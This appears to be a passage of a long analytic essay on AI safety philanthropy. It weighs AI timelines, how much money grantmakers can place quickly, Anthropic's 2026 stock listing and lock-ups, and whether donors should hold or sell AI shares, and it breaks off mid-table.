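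Some of Delaney's reasons matter more for careers than for investments. Many people in the field are young and will be more influential in ten years, which favours long timelines for them but does not apply to money. One reason to favour short timelines is that people can predict the near future better, so they can choose more useful projects for it. That helps a donor who gives now, but a donor who sells AI shares in three years will choose projects then, with the information available at the time. Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from a short-timeline plan to a long one than the reverse, which is mainly a reason to start work early.

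Two of the considerations apply directly to money. If someone thinks disaster is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger will be in unusually fast worlds, so Delaney suggests concentrating there. If someone thinks disaster is very likely, survival probably requires a long timeline, so it may be better to invest in slower worlds, where there is some hope. The threshold model gives the same result, because it favours the fast world only if the chances of success in the two worlds add up to more than 100%.

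*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that long projects can still be useful if AI arrives early, because future AI researchers could continue an unfinished research agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If this is right, the slow world has less of an advantage, because a project that needs ten years can still be useful after two. But somebody has to start the agenda before the AI researchers arrive, so the argument supports early grants more than it supports AI shares.

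Large funders have also moved towards short timelines. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says that people who took short timelines seriously are "looking increasingly correct", though it considers most of its work worth doing even if timelines are long. It is funding organisations now so that they have time to expand before new philanthropic money arrives. However, a reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's note, had the impression that the community gives medium and long timelines too little priority, perhaps because of social biases.

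### The 2027 scenario in late 2026

When Forethought published its note in January, automated AI research by the end of 2027 was an aggressive forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had described this in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

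In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates of research at Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Every forecaster in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

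This is one group's forecast, but it fits a wider pattern of underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress. Those who had expected faster progress were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

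Much of the note's description of 2027 still looks accurate. The leading developers are still American companies, safety donors hold a great deal of AI wealth, and AI is already speeding up AI research. The higher odds of that scenario change which later world it should be compared with, but they don't by themselves settle what a donor should hold, because the two-world rule gives the same answer at any odds.

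Suppose a dollar removes the same amount of takeover risk at every date, so that only K matters. Holding AI shares moves a donor's money from a later scenario towards the 2027 one. If the later scenario is 2045, each dollar moved does 34% more good by Taylor's numbers and 4% more by MacAskill's, which favours hedging. If the later scenario is 2035, each dollar moved does 23% less good by Taylor's numbers and 36% less by MacAskill's, which favours leveraging. As forecasts shorten, the early 2030s look like a more realistic alternative to 2027 than 2045 does. Taylor and MacAskill made no estimates for those years, and the best date for K could fall anywhere between their first two scenarios or somewhat after the second.

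The note's only direct remark about AI shares is that investing in the current leaders is most valuable under short timelines, because a longer wait leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them. Its advice to funders working against AI takeover is to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. A donor who accepts both judgements has a reason to own fewer of these shares than an ordinary investor would, unless they are cheap enough to buy for the profit alone.

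## Grantmakers' records: how much money the field can use quickly

MacAskill and Taylor doubted that safety funders could spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. Grantmakers published enough figures in 2026 to estimate roughly how much money the field can use that quickly. The largest funder expected to give away about $1 billion for AI work that year, and its staff said they had more money than they could find grants for.

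### From a dollar to a piece of safety work

In passive grantmaking, someone applies with a plan, and a grantmaker evaluates the plan and the people behind it. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field lacks and then looks for someone to build it. Either way, the recipient usually has to hire and train people before the money produces much.

Vetting can take a couple of months. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, Astralis Foundation promised a first reply within about four weeks and a final decision within eight. It had about $10 million to give, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research in five months. Both timelines were plans, and the actual times may have been longer.

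Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, reported that creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. He did not say how long finding a founder typically takes.

Safety organisations can take years to grow. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) gives the example of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In 2019, when MATS was a student side project, Coefficient Giving granted it $250,000. It had five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. MATS probably grew faster than Coefficient Giving's typical grantee, since Hazell had just left the funder and was describing one of its favourite successes.

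A grant to an established group might therefore pay for extra work within about six months, while a grant to a new organisation could easily take two years to do so. These totals are guesses, but the difference matters a lot to a donor who expects to sell AI shares late in a boom.

### The 2026 record

Muehlhauser wrote his post in May to recruit grantmakers. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, plus more from dozens of other funders it advises. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If a position stayed unfilled, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

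Hazell estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. One reader calculated from Hazell's figures that each grantmaker was responsible for about $10 million a year. If the same 30 to 60 people directed $1 billion in 2026, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million, so the money per grantmaker may have doubled or tripled in about a year.

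The number of people doing the safety work itself is also uncertain. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated an earlier count to about 1,400 full-time workers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, partly because it missed staff at AI companies and researchers in universities. Divided among 1,400 workers, $1 billion is more than $700,000 each, and many of them don't depend on grants. If a full-time worker costs $250,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 4,000 workers for a year. Unless the count is far too low, a large part of the money must cover several years, buy computing power or pay people who were not yet in the field.

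More money is on the way. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation increased its giving across all causes by over 50% in 2025 and more than doubled the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If only 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, twice what Good Ventures expected to give in 2026. Anthropic has since listed, but many of its employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

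Grantmaking staff have grown more slowly than the money. By Hazell's count, Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. Hazell explained that grantmakers influence large sums and busy managers can't easily check their judgement, so organisations are slow to hire them and give them authority. Experienced people who can manage others are especially hard to find. Hazell also thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly.

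### A busy grantmaker and an idle dollar

Muehlhauser's $30 million is how much money another grantmaker could place, which isn't evidence that another dollar would do a lot of good. Suppose 50 grantmakers can each place $20 million a year, and their funders have $1.5 billion available. The grantmakers place $1 billion, leaving $500 million unspent. Hiring one more grantmaker would add $20 million in grants that year, while giving the funders one more dollar would add nothing.

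The average dollar granted could still do a great deal of good. MATS may have been an excellent use of $250,000, but the next dollar might be added to the $500 million. A donor who can find projects independently may still do well, because the shortage of grantmakers leaves some good projects unfunded.

### Five organisations with room for more

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that money had to go unspent. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he said could each use another $10 million: METR, MATS, Palisade, Apollo and Tarbell. Palisade and Apollo study or test AI systems, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander offered the list as a proof of concept and called it "not really thought through".

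Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. These reasons have very different implications for another donor.

| Reason for the gap | What another donor's money would probably do |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving | A lot of good, because other money is scarcer |
| Its next project is worthwhile but below Coefficient Giving's minimum bar | Some good, but less than a grant that meets the bar |
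| It recently became able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to check | Possibly a lot of good, if the donor can check |
| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or expansion | Bring forward work that Coefficient Giving might fund later |

He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant already approved. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind.

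Neither side gave evidence about what the next $10 million would achieve at any of the five. Alexander knows the field and has evaluated grants in it, but he supplied no budgets or plans. Muehlhauser has seen confidential information about many grantees, but outsiders don't know which reason applies to which group, so they can't tell whether a gift would be very valuable or nearly redundant. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient Giving share this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That would take little effort and would help other donors avoid paying for projects that already have money coming.

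Even if Alexander is right about all five, together they would use only $50 million. At $1 billion a year, Coefficient Giving's AI grants reach that total in about 18 days. The list is therefore better evidence of what a donor could do with $100,000 than of what the field could do with another $5 billion.

### Quick grants or new organisations

Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people who know the field as temporary grantmakers to investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it is too hard to do well, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

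Muehlhauser answered that the fund mostly responds to applications, whereas his team would probably spend most of the staff time gained from the hiring round on strategy and creating organisations. Coefficient Giving had closed one call for proposals to free staff for this work. Muehlhauser also had private information that made him doubt some of the fund's grants.

The fund's grants could be good and creating organisations could still be a better use of a full-time grantmaker's time, a possibility that Alexander's argument omits. But the new organisations would have to do much more good per dollar, because creating them takes longer. Suppose a $2 million grant takes 10 working days if the grantee applies and 40 if the grantmaker has to design the project and find a founder. In a 200-day year, the grantmaker could give $40 million to applicants or $10 million to new organisations. Each dollar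 given to the new organisations would then have to do four times as much good to justify the extra time.

It might do that, since one well-chosen founder can attract people and money for years. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the value of additional grantmakers depended mainly on whether active grantmaking works, and had seen no evidence to justify confidence that it does. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far but gave no figures. New organisations also take a long time to produce results, so the strategy looks better if AI progress is slow.

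### What the minimum bar implies

If unspent money were going to become worthless, Coefficient Giving should fund almost anything that does more good than harm. A higher bar makes sense if the money can do more good later, or if weak grants have other downsides, such as taking up staff time and damaging the field's reputation.

If AI progress is slow, grantmakers can easily defend a high bar for funding, because they can use any unspent money next year. If progress is fast, some of the money they hold back will come too late, so funders should accept weaker grants now. Suppose a hastily vetted grant this year does 60% as much good per dollar as a carefully vetted one next year. Ignoring investment returns, waiting is better only if more than 60% of the money will still be usable next year.

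A commenter named Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standards of evidence rather than hire more people. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, grantmakers across the field had already become less rigorous than a year earlier. They should do this if they expect AI to advance quickly. But the rise in money per grantmaker may therefore have come with some loss of quality, and it is too early to know how much.

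### Too few grantmakers, or too few projects?

Abramovitch thought the field might already have enough grantmakers. With 1,400 workers and about 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would cover 28 workers, or about three organisations of ten people each, many of which would need only a grant renewal. Abramovitch argued that if money is plentiful and opportunities are scarce, some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

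The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who answered Abramovitch objected that the ratio leaves out everyone who could join the field with funding. Grantmakers also help grantees plan, hire and expand. Abramovitch was unconvinced, since nearly anyone could in principle join.

There is evidence that both grantmakers and excellent projects are in short supply. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough either fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving before it changed its name, also blamed staff shortages for low spending, but was surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for money when his team went looking. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, which suggests it didn't have a long queue of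 strong founders.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too, but thought grantmakers could find more of them by spending longer on the search. If so, the shortage of founders is partly a shortage of grantmaking staff. More staff would lead to more projects, though only after a delay, and more money would not directly produce staff or projects.

Grantmakers are scarce even though many people apply for the job. A rejected applicant posted an email saying that Coefficient Giving had received over 1,500 applications for its grantmaker and generalist roles, although it had earlier extended its May deadline because it had too few. Muehlhauser said the organisation often ends a hiring round with too few people above its bar and won't hire below it, partly because managers' time is scarce. Several commenters found this hard to reconcile with leaving millions of dollars idle. Hiring a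 weaker candidate would take up some of a good manager's time, but it is difficult to say who is right without knowing how much.

Coefficient Giving has no such trouble in global health. It and Good Ventures have now committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell has spent nearly two decades finding and checking such programmes, and many can expand by doing the same work in more places. A safety research group usually can't, because its next project may need a new idea and someone who can lead it.

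### What could work within two years

The quickest way to place more money is to give larger grants to existing groups, which already have managers and methods in place and are known to the funder. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. But placing an extra $1 billion in $10 million grants would take 100 groups able to use that much, and a group that doubles in size has to compete with everyone else for good people.

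Another option is regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets and lets them choose the grants. Peter Slattery suggested in a comment that newcomers could start with very small grants and earn larger budgets by doing well. This could begin within months and would also train grantmakers. But another commenter pointed out that legal and administrative costs depend on the number of grants and hardly at all on their size. A hundred grants of $50,000 would move only $5 million and create about a hundred times as much paperwork as a single large grant.

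Building new funds takes longer. In global health, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers new funds $200,000 to $10 million over up to 24 months, or $10 million to more than $50 million over up to 36 months. Coefficient Giving hopes that each fund could eventually direct $100 million or more from other donors. A similar programme for AI safety, started now, might not reach full size until 2029.

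Funders can also share evaluators through Lightcone Commons, a platform that has completed its first round of grants. Donors split the cost of projects they all like and don't have to commit money in advance, so they can join late in a boom without building their own teams. Sharing evaluators avoids duplicated vetting, but the evaluators still have to find projects worth funding.

Prizes need less judgement beforehand, because the funder pays whoever reaches a stated goal. The time it takes someone to reach the goal varies a great deal. In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and a team won it in 2004. No vehicle finished the first race for self-driving vehicles run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in March 2004, but five finished the next race 19 months later. Prizes could work for safety goals that judges can check, such as breaking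 a particular defence or reproducing an important result. They work poorly when the goal is a system that stays honest in situations nobody has tested, or when a small group needs money to begin. An advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product once someone makes it, also needs a clear specification.

Part of the difficulty may be that applicants have to do too much. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) argues that a single application currently combines three jobs, including working out what the field needs and designing a project. Field strategists could identify those needs and publish projects for others to take up. That could help people who would run a project well but wouldn't have thought of it, though someone would still have to hire the strategists.

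Money can also buy computing power, which avoids some of the delays of hiring, although experiments are needed to measure how much safety work the computing power produces. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant, which is useful to one researcher but tiny compared with the sums Coefficient Giving has to give out.

For the next year or two, larger grants to existing groups and more part-time evaluators look like the best prospects. Both could plausibly absorb hundreds of millions of dollars, but there is little evidence in the record that they could absorb tens of billions.

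### If safety funds triple or halve

All the 2026 figures come from a period when AI is advancing quickly and funders' holdings have done well, so they can't show how much an extra dollar would have achieved if progress had been slower. Most also come from funders or former staff, often in posts meant to attract applicants, and recruiters have reason to stress how much difference each new hire will make. Favaloro's earlier account shows that the shortage of grantmakers existed before the present boom.

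Past staff growth allows a rough comparison of future scenarios. Suppose grantmakers can grant at most $1 billion a year today, and the money available in two years depends on AI share prices. If staff grows at Coefficient Giving's past rate, the field will have 1.6 to 1.8 times as many grantmakers by then.

| | AI shares halve | AI shares triple | AI shares rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available per year | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
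| Money grantmakers can place at today's pace | $1.6–1.8 billion | $1.6–1.8 billion | $1.6–1.8 billion |
| Pace needed to place it all, compared with today | 0.3 times | 1.6–1.9 times | 5.4–6.3 times |

At today's pace, grantmakers could place an extra dollar if AI shares had halved, but not if shares had tripled. This is a reason for mission leveraging, because almost none of an extra dollar could be used if AI progress were fast. But grantmakers can speed up. The money per grantmaker seems to have grown between 2025 and 2026 by about as much as the tripling would require, so a moderate boom might not leave much money unused. A tenfold rise would be much harder to handle, unless AI takes over a large part of vetting or safety research.

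A small donor may be able to avoid the queue. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants totalling just over $1 million. One paid $200,000 for a six-month project to test how well AI models manipulate people, so that European regulators would have results before their enforcement powers began in August. A donor who sold AI shares in January could have funded it, while one who sold in September would have missed the deadline. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that many opportunities will expire in this way and argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, including training for young people who are choosing careers now.

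## Financial records: when AI wealth becomes spendable

Mission hedging works only if a rise in AI shares can pay for safety work soon afterwards. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is the clearest evidence so far of how long that takes.

### From a share price to a grant

An employee of a private AI company can become rich on paper without being able to spend that wealth. Private shares have no public market, so the employee has to wait until the company arranges a sale to outside investors or lists its shares. After a listing, insiders may not sell until the lock-up period ends.

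Americans whose shares have risen can usually avoid any tax on the gain by donating the shares instead of selling them and donating the cash. Many donors therefore put shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account in which the money is irrevocably given but can stay indefinitely before going to a working charity. They get the tax deduction when the shares go in. These funds have no annual payout requirement (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so after that neither tax nor law gives donors a reason to distribute the money quickly.

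Someone then has to choose a grant, and the recipient has to hire people. This takes about six months for an established group and two years for a new organisation, according to rough estimates from grantmakers' records.

It is hard to predict how long money will sit in donor-advised funds. Adam Nash, who runs a company that provides these funds to Anthropic's staff, told Pollard that he expects people working in AI to give quickly because they already see its effects. The historian Benjamin Soskis also expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did, but finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

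### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders therefore cashed out only about $2 billion. The listing set a public price for the shares they kept, but it gave them almost no money to donate.

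Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, ending by May 17, 2027. The seven founders face one of up to 365 days, but may be able to sell some shares after about 180. Either lock-up can end early after the company reports certain quarterly results.

The lock-up is less strict than those figures suggest. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the release schedule from the prospectus, the offering's legal document. Current and former staff and insiders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that a draft filed on November 10 capped these early sales at 10% of the group's locked holdings. Further batches, not limited to staff, follow on December 15, January 5, January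 19 and February 2. By then holders will have been free to sell about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of all locked-up shares. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company's annual results.

Most of the shares can't be sold right away, but the first tenth can. If staff and former staff gave 1% of the shares they could sell on the first day to AI safety, the field would get about $260 million, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI grants from its main donors in 2026. For the next few months, the shortage of people to find and check grants may delay safety work more than the lock-up does.

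### Three pools of promised money

| | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | The company decides |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | about $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Donors may leave it in donor-advised funds |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Mostly by November 2027 | Each founder can withdraw |

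The second row uses an estimate from the news site TechCrunch, reported by Canelakes, of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one.

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, and was to start with 5% of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the listing price. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the shares, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice its value at listing. The fund would then grow faster than the share price when AI does well, as a mission hedger would want. But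 a hedger also needs to spend the money in time, and Anthropic has not announced when the fund will pay anything out.

The founders' pledges are the least certain. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

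*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, the seven stakes are worth $139 billion, and 80% of that gives the $112 billion figure. A few weeks earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price. The pledges gained more than $30 billion on paper between the two estimates, but the amount charities could spend did not change.

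Founders often keep their shares to keep voting control, but Anthropic's founders have less need to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. They could apparently give away most of their wealth and keep that vote.

Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so as not to profit from it personally. They can't change their minds, as the founders can with their pledges, but someone still has to sell the shares and choose the grants.

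Nobody has reserved any of the three pools for AI safety. Anthropic gives helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts as an example of how its fund could be used, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for employees' money. If 5% of the total went to AI safety, the field would receive about $12 billion, equal to twelve years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at the 2026 rate.

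### How far AI gets in the meantime

A lock-up lasts the same number of days however fast AI progresses, so AI advances much further before it ends if progress is fast. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 3 in 180 days and 10 in 365 days, compared with 1.8 and 3.3 at the older, slower rate.

After that, the money still has to be turned into safety work. The table shows when work could begin if each donor sells as soon as all their shares can be sold, and how much the time horizon would have grown since the listing at the faster rate.

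| | Extra work at an established group | Work at a new organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Small donor with listed shares, selling now | Mid-2027: 3 times | Late 2028: 100 times |
| Employee, selling in May 2027 | Late 2027: 10 times | Mid-2029: 320 times |
| Founder, selling in November 2027 | Mid-2028: 32 times | Late 2029: 1,000 times |

A hundredfold increase from the working-week tasks of November 2026 would bring models to tasks that take a person about two working years. The larger multiples are hard to take literally because no one knows whether the trend will last three more years. But even the small donor's money would reach a new organisation very late. In this table, the time needed to build an organisation matters more than the lock-up.

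### Startup shares: Tallinn and FTX

The wait can be much longer for people who invest before a company lists. Jaan Tallinn helped fund Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, more than five years before the listing. In an online discussion of that investment, he said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. One reason he gave was that his philanthropy is more needed in worlds where AI progresses faster, which is also what mission hedgers assume. He did not estimate how much more it is needed in those worlds.

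A reader asked Tallinn whether he could get any money out of Anthropic before it was too late. He replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving, and that in very short timelines his policy of investing in startups "does not work too well". This admission is useful because Tallinn has tried the strategy with his own money and still favours it in general. The long wait may still turn out to have been worth it if the transition is several years away.

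The FTX case went worse. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2022. He had promised to give away most of his fortune, and his foundation supported AI safety among other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its administrators sold about two-thirds of the Anthropic shares in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest within a few months for about $450 million. The money went towards repaying creditors, and payments under the bankruptcy plan began in February 2025.

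The stake was a good investment and would have been a far better one if it had been kept. It was about 8% of Anthropic in early 2024. If later share sales had halved that percentage, the stake would have been worth around $60 billion at the listing price. But the shares belonged to a company that owed its customers billions, so the charities had no claim on them.

Few donors are likely to commit fraud on that scale, so the case shows little about normal delays, but it does show the risk of leaving money meant for charity in the donor's own name. A donor who gets divorced, loses a lawsuit or goes bankrupt may be unable to honour a pledge. Moving the shares to a charity early removes much of this risk, although a court can sometimes reclaim gifts made while the donor was insolvent.

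### When the delay defeats a hedge

A small donor who buys shares in a listed AI company or a chip maker faces none of these restrictions. They can sell on any trading day, usually have the cash one business day later, and can give it to a charity within about a week. Outside investors have been able to do the same with Anthropic's shares since November 19.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the transition comes two years after AI shares jump in the fast-progress world, and the donor would have ten years to spend their money in the slow-progress one. The donor could spread useful grants evenly over that time, but can't start any work until the delay has passed. The usable share is then

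(time available − delay) / time available

| | Delay | Usable share, fast world | Usable share, slow world | How much more good a usable dollar must do in the fast world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | 6 months | 75% | 95% | 1.3 times |
| Employee's lock-up | 12 months | 50% | 90% | 1.8 times |
| Founder's lock-up | 18 months | 25% | 85% | 3.4 times |

Each delay includes six months for an established group to start work. The last column gives the break-even point for hedging, assuming AI shares and the alternative have the same average return. In the earlier example with the easier problem, a usable dollar did 3.35 times as much good in the fast world. At that ratio, the small donor and the employee would still gain from hedging, but the founder would lose very slightly.

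The delay matters much less if the shares rise earlier. If the fast world allows five years instead of two, the founder could use 70% of the money and would need a ratio of only 1.2. If it allows one year, the small donor could use half of the money, and the employee and the founder could use none.

The lock-up is also temporary and should be over for everyone at Anthropic by late November 2027. If the shares jump in 2028, even a founder could sell quickly. The lock-up is therefore a serious objection to hedging with these shares only if the decisive period comes in the next year or two. The objection remains strong for shares in unlisted companies, because nobody can be sure when owners will be able to sell. If AI shares make most of their gains in the last few months before the transition, hedging fails even for someone who can sell in a day.

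### Bringing the money forward

An employee who wants to fund safety work before May could borrow. Suppose they have $1 million in locked shares and borrow $100,000 for six months at 8% a year. The interest is $4,000, so the loan is worth taking if a dollar does at least about 4% more good now than in six months. The shares would still cover the debt if they lost 80% of their value. They would not cover a $300,000 loan after the same fall, and the charity would already have spent the money.

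Lock-up agreements often forbid using shares as collateral, so a lender might want the loan secured by the employee's salary or other property, which limits its size. Borrowing also adds a debt while leaving the employee just as exposed to the price of AI shares.

Two donors can also trade. Suppose one has $100,000 in cash for a malaria charity, while the other has locked shares and wants to support AI safety. The first gives $100,000 to AI safety now, and the second gives the same amount to the malaria charity in May. Both causes receive the same amount as they would have without the trade, but AI safety gets it sooner and the malaria charity gets it later. The trade makes sense only if getting the money sooner helps AI safety more than the delay harms the malaria charity. The first donor also has to trust the second, whose shares may fall and whose promise may be hard to enforce.

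Large funders with cash can do something similar without a contract by spending their own money sooner if they expect AI wealth to arrive later. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, it cited its expectation that such work would receive considerably more funding in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response. Spending early requires no lender, but it leaves a budget shortfall if the new donors never appear.

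Charities can also prepare before they have the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investments this year to build a supply chain for the mobile phones that recipients need. A safety group could similarly start recruiting once a donor has pledged money, but it can't safely rely on the pledge to pay salaries, because the donor may withdraw it. A second donor could guarantee the first year's budget. If that budget is $1 million and the pledge has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the guarantee costs $200,000 on average and lets the group begin a year earlier. That seems a good use of a mid-sized donor's money, although the guarantor has to keep the full $1 million available.

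Anthropic itself doesn't have to wait for the lock-up to end, since it received $91.6 billion in cash. It has pledged $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco area, and the first grants came to $500,000, or 1% of the pledge. So even a company that can give immediately may pay the money out slowly.

### Does a 2026 dollar buy more than a 2028 dollar?

*We need unhobbled donors* gives several reasons why a 2026 dollar can buy things that a 2028 dollar can't. By 2028, some political decisions will already have been made. New researchers and founders need time to learn the field, and organisations need years to earn the trust of officials and AI companies. The first groups to define the policy debate will shape what later groups have to argue about.

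The claim about politics has already passed one small test. The American midterm elections took place on November 3, and Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Anyone who was waiting for the listing in order to support a candidate missed the election by 16 days. (What such support would have achieved is a separate matter.)

The claims about training and trust are plausible, but they depend more on the date of the transition. Someone who enters a fellowship in early 2027 might be doing useful research by 2028, while someone who enters in late 2028 might not be ready until 2030. That delay is decisive if AI research becomes fully automated in 2029, but modest if that happens in 2040. Other kinds of spending lose little value if delayed. A donor can't pay today for a test of a model that doesn't exist yet, and spending on computing power for safety experiments may achieve more in 2028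 if AI systems can run the experiments by then.

The essay was too pessimistic about the wait. It appeared before Anthropic had announced a listing and treated one as distant, but the company filed publicly in October and employees could sell some shares by late November. The money may still reach charities slowly.

The essay is only partly right that giving too early costs little compared with giving too late. A donor who gives $100,000 now and then sees ten years of slow progress has given up about $63,000 in returns at 5% a year. A donor who waits and then sees a very fast takeoff may lose the value of the whole gift. The second loss is larger, but the donor also has to consider how likely each is.

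A donor does more good by waiting from 2026 to 2028 if the factor by which the money grows, multiplied by the fraction that is usable, is greater than the number of 2028 dollars needed to do as much good as one 2026 dollar. If AI shares triple by 2028 and 60% of the money is usable, giving now is better only if a dollar does more than 1.8 times as much good today as a usable dollar will in 2028. If the shares halve and all the money is usable, the threshold is 0.5. With equal odds of each, it is 1.15, assuming a usable 2028 dollar does the same good in both cases.

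Funding a fellowship place that would otherwise go unfilled, or a founder who would otherwise take another job in January, could easily pass that test. A further grant to a group that already has two years of funding probably wouldn't. The essay gives good reasons to look for projects that pass, but no estimate of how many there are. Donors who have found such a project have a reason to sell shares now, even if they expect those shares to rise.

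## Experiments: how well money buys automated safety research

A donor who sells listed AI shares can have the cash in days, but a new organisation may need two years to turn it into research. Renting computing power is much faster. If AI agents could do safety research well, a group with a suitable project could spend millions of dollars on computing power within weeks, so money that arrived late in a boom might still be usable. The agents would also be more capable if AI had advanced quickly. Together, these effects could make each dollar more valuable if AI progress is fast, even if grantmakers and founders stayed scarce.

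### When everyone's research gets cheaper

In the earlier threshold example, a hedger who could work only on the harder problem needed a dollar to buy more than eight times as much research in the fast world as in the slow one. That calculation assumed that everyone else did the same amount of research in both worlds. But cheap AI labour would help other safety researchers too, so total research in the fast world would rise towards the point where one more unit of it could decide the outcome.

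The table shows the good a dollar does in the fast world divided by the good it does in the slow world. In the fast world, AI labour multiplies both total research and the research a dollar buys by the factor in the first column.

| Factor | Harder problem | Easier problem |
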